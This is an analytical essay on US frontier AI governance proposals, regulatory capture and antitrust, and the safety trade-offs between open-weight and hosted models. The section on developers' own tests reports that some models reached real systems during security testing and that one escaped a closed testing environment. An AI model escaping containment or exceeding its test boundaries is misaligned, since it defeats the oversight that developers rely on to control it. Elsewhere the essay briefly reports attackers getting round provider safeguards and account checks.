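Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision in a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI promises not to burden start-ups unnecessarily, but Khan calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered" because the blueprint sets no threshold and does not settle who pays for compliance. The cost of audits and testing could therefore hold back a start-up that reaches the frontier.

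Khan's more important criticism concerns measurement. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies, using measurements the companies supply. Khan writes that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." If CAISI based its test of automated AI research on one laboratory's internal tasks, a rival that organised its research differently might score lower without being any less dangerous, and so stay outside the rules.

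Khan accepts that CAISI needs industry expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. She adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them itself instead of relying on private assessors whom the companies pay.

The timing could also create a gap, because Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. The blueprint doesn't always favour closed developers, though. Khan points out that its incident reporting in effect exempts open-weight models, because their developers cannot observe most incidents.

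### Google's blueprint

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes giving industry a formal role in regulation. Companies would fund a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), which a federal agency would supervise. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google bases the proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers in this way.

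FARO could base its rules partly on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, and Google recommends building on DeepMind's framework. So the same companies could write the guidelines, fund the regulator that adopts them, and hold seats on its board.

Companies would join FARO if they had developed a frontier model. Google calls training compute an insufficient test but would accept 10^26 FLOP as a first criterion until FARO or a government standards agency wrote a criterion based on capability. On Epoch AI's list from May 2026, only xAI and OpenAI had models above that threshold, though such lists are unreliable. If FARO's members chose the industry directors, a temporary compute threshold could determine who helped write the permanent rule.

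The first audits would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, and the company could fix problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Illinois, by contrast, requires companies to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Walker (2026) calls Google's proposed audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, but the full paper says FARO could later require more demanding ones.

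The idea quickly gained support. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body on 14 July, and Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Fortune (2026) reports favourable comments from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks. Support from competitors suggests that the plan may be fair to the largest companies, but is little evidence of how it would treat smaller ones.

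### Would the proposals hurt their authors?

About a week after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which supports government power to block dangerous releases, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. It opposes letting a federal law override state laws unless that law is at least as strong as its own framework.

| Author | What it already does | What could hurt it |
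|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publishes a safety framework and model reports; works with CAISI on testing before release | Annual audits against its own framework, delays for testing, liability for severe harm |
| Google | Has a safety framework; belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | Binding rules under federal supervision, later audits of the models themselves |
| Anthropic | Publishes a safety framework, model reports and risk reports | Blocked releases, fines that rise with revenue, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP |

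Some of these burdens are real. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of not assigning the risk tiers its framework promised, the kind of lapse an annual audit should find. Anthropic's threshold could cover Claude models that the state laws miss, since Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Google risks least at first, because its early audits would be confidential and would test only its compliance with rules it had written itself.

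### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic already chooses to pay for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and reports. If a law required all of these, its rivals would have to pay for them too before they could release a frontier model.

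Provos thinks exempting small laboratories does not answer this, because a challenger would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor. He notes that Anthropic's spending test could apply to a laboratory before it had sold anything, and that the capability test it suggests for later could cover more companies.

Provos also sees a commercial motive. Rules that delayed cheap models would help Anthropic keep its prices high. A million tokens of input cost $1.40 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $10 with Anthropic's Fable 5. For a million tokens of output, the prices are $4.40 and $50.

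He adds that Anthropic described the danger differently when its own products were at stake. It had presented Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a reason for urgent action. After researchers at Amazon got around a safeguard on Fable 5 and export controls forced the model offline, Anthropic stressed that less capable models could reproduce the researchers' results. The two positions are compatible, because the researchers mostly obtained minor, already known flaws, whereas Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones. But the episode shows that a company may describe similar abilities as alarming or ordinary depending on what it wants from the government.

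In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to separate the safeguards it would adopt alone from stronger ones that it said needed action by the whole industry or the government. Provos also argues that this change lets Anthropic keep expanding while it asks for a law that would make its rivals copy its safety programme.

Some officials share his suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

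### Replies to the accusation

A company that sincerely believed in the danger might behave much the same way. If careful testing delays a release by a month, a company that tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has good reason to want a rule that requires both to test. Anthropic's February policy fits this explanation as well as it fits Provos's.

The details of Anthropic's proposal also make it ineffective against low-priced rivals. Provos concedes that its financial thresholds may spare the developers of GLM and Kimi, whose low prices are central to his argument. The duties would most likely fall on Anthropic and its richest competitors. He replies that a later capability threshold could cover the cheaper models, but legislators would have to adopt it first. OpenAI's promise to protect small companies is weaker evidence of good faith because its blueprint doesn't define the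 threshold.

Supporters of open weights also have a stake in the rules. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and reportedly campaigned with the Little Tech Association against restrictions on them. Provos, who has written in favour of open models, develops an open-source tool that works with them. A company with a commercial motive can still be right about safety, as the US government accepted in the Allied Tube case. A sincere company can also propose a rule that shuts out competitors.

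### What evidence would distinguish the motives?

A company's support for an expensive rule is weak evidence that it isn't seeking an advantage, because it can profit from a rule that costs its rivals more. Support for a provision that hurts the company more than its rivals is stronger evidence. Anthropic's 10^25 threshold may be such a provision, if Anthropic trains its models with less compute than its competitors do. The training compute totals for all the leading models would show whether this is true, but many companies do not publish theirs, and Kaplan gave only an upper limit for most of Anthropic's models.

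A company's response to cheaper ways of meeting a standard would also be evidence of its motives. Suppose a bill required every developer to monitor how people use its model, and an amendment let open-weight developers instead show that their model stayed harmless after hostile retraining. A company that cared only about safety would have little reason to oppose the amendment if the protection were equal. A company's position on public funding for evaluations is a similar test, because that funding would lower costs for new entrants. OpenAI asks for grants to organisations that assess models, and Anthropic wants governments and industry to ensure that independent evaluators have enough money. Both positions count slightly in the companies' favour, although supporting a public subsidy costs them almost nothing.

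Private documents would be more informative than public essays. The case for capture would be much stronger if they showed a company asking legislators to weaken audits it praised in public, or its staff discussing a safety rule mainly as a way to slow a competitor.

### When does cooperation on safety break antitrust law?

American companies can legally lobby the government together for regulation. Private agreements between competitors are riskier because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade.

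On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

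Four people who subscribe to AI services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow their progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages. If a court found that the slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe three times the $100 million loss, or $300 million.

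*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Relying on public statements may be a weakness, because several chief executives can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing to one. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, although companies can cooperate on safety without delaying any product. The complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that argument, companies may be less willing to openly ask for legal permission.

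No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might also help establish motive.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a special exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision about professional engineers. The Court struck down the engineers' ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public.

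The scope of the requested exemption is in dispute. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law permits more joint safety work than this debate suggests.

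Khan notes that existing safe harbours for cybersecurity typically cover the sharing of narrow technical facts, such as signs that an attacker has entered a network. Evaluation methods are more commercially sensitive, and companies could use the same discussions to coordinate release practices or capability thresholds. OpenAI's proposed shared limits based on perplexity would raise this problem directly. Four companies that all sell hosted models could also agree on limits that suited their own training recipes, with no open-weight specialist taking part.

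Several of the Chamber's experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. A letter would give them some reassurance and could set limits on what they discuss, but it would not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'. Another expert recommended working through a standards organisation. That would give open-weight developers a say only if they could join and vote on fair terms. In the Allied Tube case, steel companies denied makers of plastic conduit those terms by packing a meeting.

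## Do these unequal burdens make anyone safer?

A rule that burdens one kind of model improves safety only if it prevents more harm than it shifts to models outside the rule. Someone who can't get the model they want to misuse may give up or may download another. Law-abiding users can switch too, sometimes to a model with weaker safeguards. *Model Panic*, a paper from the think tank R Street, argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily.

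### A worked example

The net benefit of a rule over a year is

B = H(1 − sk) − U

where H is the harm that people would have caused with the covered model if the rule had not stopped them, and s is the share of those people who switch to a model outside the rule. The harm each of them causes with the new model, relative to the old one, is k. U is the extra harm that arises because ordinary users switch as well.

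Suppose an American company cancels an open-weight release because the model fails a compulsory test. Criminals would have caused $10 million of harm a year with it, and 70 percent of them use a foreign open-weight model instead. Some businesses build on the foreign model too, and because attackers can trick it more easily, those businesses lose an extra $2 million a year to security breaches. The table varies these invented figures, and its last row considers a rule that restricts a hosted model instead.

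| Situation | s | k | U | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign model is weaker | 0.7 | 0.6 | $2 million | $3.8 million |
| The foreign model is equally capable | 0.7 | 1 | $2 million | $1 million |
| It is equally capable and more businesses switch | 0.7 | 1 | $5 million | –$2 million |
| The rule restricts a hosted model, and the foreign one has no working safeguards | 0.7 | 1.5 | $2 million | –$2.5 million |

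Restricting a hosted model can backfire because people who switch to another model also escape the hosted model's filters and monitoring, so each of them may do more damage than before. This is less likely when the restricted model is open, since a criminal could have removed the safeguards from either that model or its replacement.

The share of customers who switch depends on what the rule does to the covered model. A disclosure duty barely changes its price. Anthropic's Fable 5 already costs $8.60 more per million input tokens than Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If compliance raised Anthropic's price by 1 percent, the difference would grow to $8.70, and a customer who had accepted the original difference would be unlikely to leave over the extra 10 cents. A ban or a cancelled release makes the model unavailable, so it can cause far more customers to switch.

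Timing also matters, because k stays close to zero until a foreign open model can do what the American one does. Suppose misuse would cost $1 million a month and foreign developers need five months to catch up. Keeping the American weights private would then prevent about $5 million of harm over those five months. After that it would prevent much less, unless defenders had used the time to repair the weaknesses.

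### How far do open models trail closed ones?

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. It matched each open model with earlier closed models that scored about the same, then counted the months between their release dates.

Most of the evidence came from 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the strongest models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI had measured a wider gap of six to ten months for open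 models released between January and September 2025.

Raising the budget to 50 million tokens per task did not change which closed models the open models matched. The estimate is weaker at the top of the difficulty range because only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. It warned that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump it saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

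The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that open developers had not matched that jump by July. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same test. But UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached that stage in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Risk analysts at RANE (2026) described GLM-5.2 as almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Even if that is right, an attacker still has to turn a vulnerability into a working attack, and the open models were much worse at this.

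The gap differs by subject. Within a day of its launch, Kimi K3 took first place from Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for programming the visible part of websites, according to The Wire China (2026). AISI had earlier used outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking range, a network with no planted flaw. If no open model can do the same, the gap in cyber capability has probably widened since July.

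Open models are also cheaper, which partly makes up for their weakness. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help against many poorly defended targets, but not if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step.

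k is therefore probably close to one for attacks that the best closed models could already carry out a year ago, and restricting a single American model does little to prevent them. For now, k is close to zero for attacks that only the newest closed models can carry out. A rule that delays the publication of dangerous weights does the most good for the most capable models, where AISI has the fewest measurements.

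### Who relies on Chinese open-weight models?

A user who switches from an American model to an open-weight one will probably choose a Chinese model. According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

Figures for how many people use them are poor. The Jamestown Foundation, citing a Chinese business newspaper, reports that Chinese models accounted for over half of global token use for the first time in February 2026. That figure combines hosted and open models. Tokens that companies process on their own computers also seem very hard to count, so the true share could be quite different. The think tank CFG says that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate the adoption of open-weight models worldwide, a narrower and more believable claim.

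Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese open models. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, says they have gained users in the United States because they cost less, and that Microsoft was reportedly considering a version of DeepSeek hosted there. African developers also choose models on practical grounds, according to Munga (2026) in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. They consider what they can afford, what they can get access to and how much control they keep.

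Governments build on open weights too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* examines the 50 language model projects in an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The essay's author co-wrote the index. Of the 40 projects that disclose how they build their models, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both, so more than half depend on someone else's weights. Governments can choose weights that aren't Chinese, but the strongest open model is usually Chinese.

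These users would lose if China closed its models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 analysis by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, examines what this could mean for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. It treats Beijing's draft export controls as a sign of a possible shift away from its long support for open weights. Before October, China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, up to barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited in CNAS (2026).

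Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let companies publish basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models in the country. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control, and notes that open releases have continued.

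Chinese limits on frontier weights would make American limits more effective. A criminal who could not get a new American model would have to settle for an older Chinese one, so k would fall. Without Chinese limits, an American rule mainly changes which country supplies open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries. Displacement would be smallest if both governments restricted publication, but the countries in the index would then have few strong models left to build on.

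### Misuse traced to open and hosted models

Attackers use both open and hosted models, often together. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the NCSC's account, in which attackers were pairing automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models to people the provider would reject, so attackers can get around the provider's account checks without stealing the model's weights.

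ARTEX, the framework that most concerned the NCSC, is an open-source program that runs a whole attack by sending instructions to whatever language model its user connects. Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches, and the security firm CrowdStrike found ARTEX files on the attackers' servers. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, reports that the attackers mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. He concludes that closing accounts no longer stops attackers once they run open-weight models themselves.

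The Korean case supports him only partly. According to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), the suspect also used Claude Code, which relies on Anthropic's hosted models. DeepSeek sells hosted access as well as publishing weights, so the attackers may not have run its model on their own machines. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a separate espionage campaign that also combined DeepSeek with another commercial model.

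Other attackers have moved from hosted services to models they run themselves. Vehent cites a finding by Google's threat researchers that a group linked to China installed open-weight models inside the cloud systems it had broken into, using its victims' computing power. The Korean security company Genians found several signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky has used or experimented with models on its own computers.

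| Episode | Model | Who could have cut off access? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic, which did |
| Russian malware used against Ukraine, 2025 | Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, through Hugging Face's API | Hugging Face |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek, with Claude Code and others | Anthropic for Claude Code; for DeepSeek, it depends on where the attackers ran it |
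| Models installed in victims' cloud systems | Open-weight models | The victim or its cloud company, after noticing the break-in |
| Kimsuky's local models | Models on the group's own computers | Nobody |

The Ukrainian episode shows that open-weight models are not always beyond control. Vehent describes how the malware queried Qwen for commands through an outside company's service, and that company could have blocked the requests.

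Public counts of misuse are not enough to determine whether hosted or open models do more harm. Most of the known cases come from providers that inspected their own records. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Hosted misuse is therefore overrepresented in the record. But some hosted misuse can also go uncounted, because a security company that finds a DeepSeek setting in an attacker's files may not find a hosted account the same attacker used.

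Neither kind of model gave the attackers new methods. The NCSC said the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This limits what a frontier rule could have achieved. A mid-range open model was enough to attack the Korean banks, where the faults included services that showed customers' data to anyone who supplied the right number.

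### Incidents in the developers' own tests

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while the developer or its contractor still controlled the model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Meta's model was available only as a hosted service at the time, and OpenAI's had escaped from a closed testing environment.

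Keeping the models closed did not prevent these incidents, though it let the developers stop the models and change how they tested them. A rule that applied only to open releases would not have covered any of these incidents. A better safeguard would be to require every developer to isolate models during dangerous tests, which would burden open and closed developers about equally.

The danger from governments may also have little to do with how a company releases its models. Anthropic, which sells hosted access, has written that open weights are irrelevant to its concern about authoritarian states, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company secretly trained for China's army. Rules on publishing models would not apply to a model kept secret in this way.

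### What openness does for safety

Private hosting is the best-supported safety benefit of open weights. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the model's developer. UK AISI adds that a downloaded model is a dependable base because its developer cannot change or withdraw it. A bank that has tested one version of a security tool can keep using that version.

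When a US export directive took Mythos and Fable offline in June 2026, any company that relied on one of them to find flaws in its own software lost that protection. According to an article in Lawfare, American providers lost trust that will be hard to rebuild, even though the government reversed its decision. The American defence contractor Palantir then advised customers abroad to use open weights so that they could "control their fate".

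That independence is limited because, although the copy keeps working, its owner still relies on the original developer for the next version, and a six-month-old model may be a poor defence against a new one. CFG warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, similarly argues that China gives the weights away to sell the technology around them and control the resulting dependency.

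Open weights also let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. But CFG notes that people who download a model can use the same access to remove its protections, which makes this benefit less clear than in ordinary open-source software.

### What custody does for safety

Custody lets a provider notice misuse and stop it, and Vehent lists several cases. Microsoft and OpenAI closed the accounts of five state-affiliated groups in February 2024, and by October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks. Anthropic shut down the Chinese campaign in the table above. According to ISACA, AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign, and people stepped in at only four to six points in each intrusion.

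These cases are good evidence that monitoring can find attackers, but weaker evidence of how much harm it prevents, because a group that loses its account can open another, buy access from a reseller or move to an open model. Even so, a ban delays attackers, and the provider's records can help investigators warn the victims. An attacker who runs a local model leaves no such records. The security writer cyberwarrior76 observes in *THE OFFLINE TURN* that providers' records have supplied most of what the public knows about hostile uses of AI.

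The two kinds of release differ most clearly in whether they can be withdrawn. People can copy weights as easily as they can copy software such as ARTEX. Its author may have taken it down, but Cox (2026) spoke to several people for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* who were still offering it to anyone. Anthropic, by contrast, could make Fable unavailable worldwide.

The strength of these benefits depends on how dangerous the model is. For a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, privacy and independence may well matter more than being able to withdraw it. For a model that could take over a well-defended network, a few months of custody would give software makers time to fix the flaws the model can find before anyone could use it without restrictions. AISI calls this preparation time, and it helps only if organisations use it.

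### Why nobody can simply measure the effect

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a frontier safety rule on releases, prices, entry or harm. The loss of Fable comes closest to a natural experiment, because it was sudden and affected one company's models. Rivals reacted at once. According to Lawfare, the Japanese AI company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

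Advertisements and predictions do not show how many customers moved. A researcher could compare downloads of open models before and after 12 June, but GLM-5.2 also came out that month, so a rise might only reflect a better open model. The restriction was also an export control that made the models unavailable, which is very different from a duty to publish a safety framework.

It is hard to study how rules affect releases because outsiders rarely learn about the models that companies decide not to publish. Meta gave security and performance as its reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary, but nobody outside the company can tell whether a law influenced the decision. Effects on prices are also hard to measure because prices fall quickly for other reasons. If the cost of a given ability halves in a year, a rule that adds 1 percent to it will be almost impossible to detect in the trend.

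Researchers also have very few developers to compare. The studies of Basel II and the GDPR could compare many banks and websites, but Epoch AI's list from May 2026 had only three models above the American compute threshold. The leading developers sell to customers in most countries, so a framework one writes for California probably changes its conduct everywhere, leaving no unaffected market for comparison. Several had also adopted similar policies before any law required them.

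Harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without one would be about 82 percent without the rule and 90 percent with it, so a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the rule had worked. Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to count, but other causes can outweigh a law's effect on them. Attacks rose from September 2026, the month after the EU's enforcement powers began, but more likely causes than enforcement include ARTEX, which came out in July, and cheaper models.

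The most useful missing number is s, the share of attackers who switch to another model after losing access to one. Investigators could estimate it if they recorded which models an attacker tried before the one that worked. CrowdStrike recovered the session histories of the Korean attackers, so the necessary records exist in some cases.
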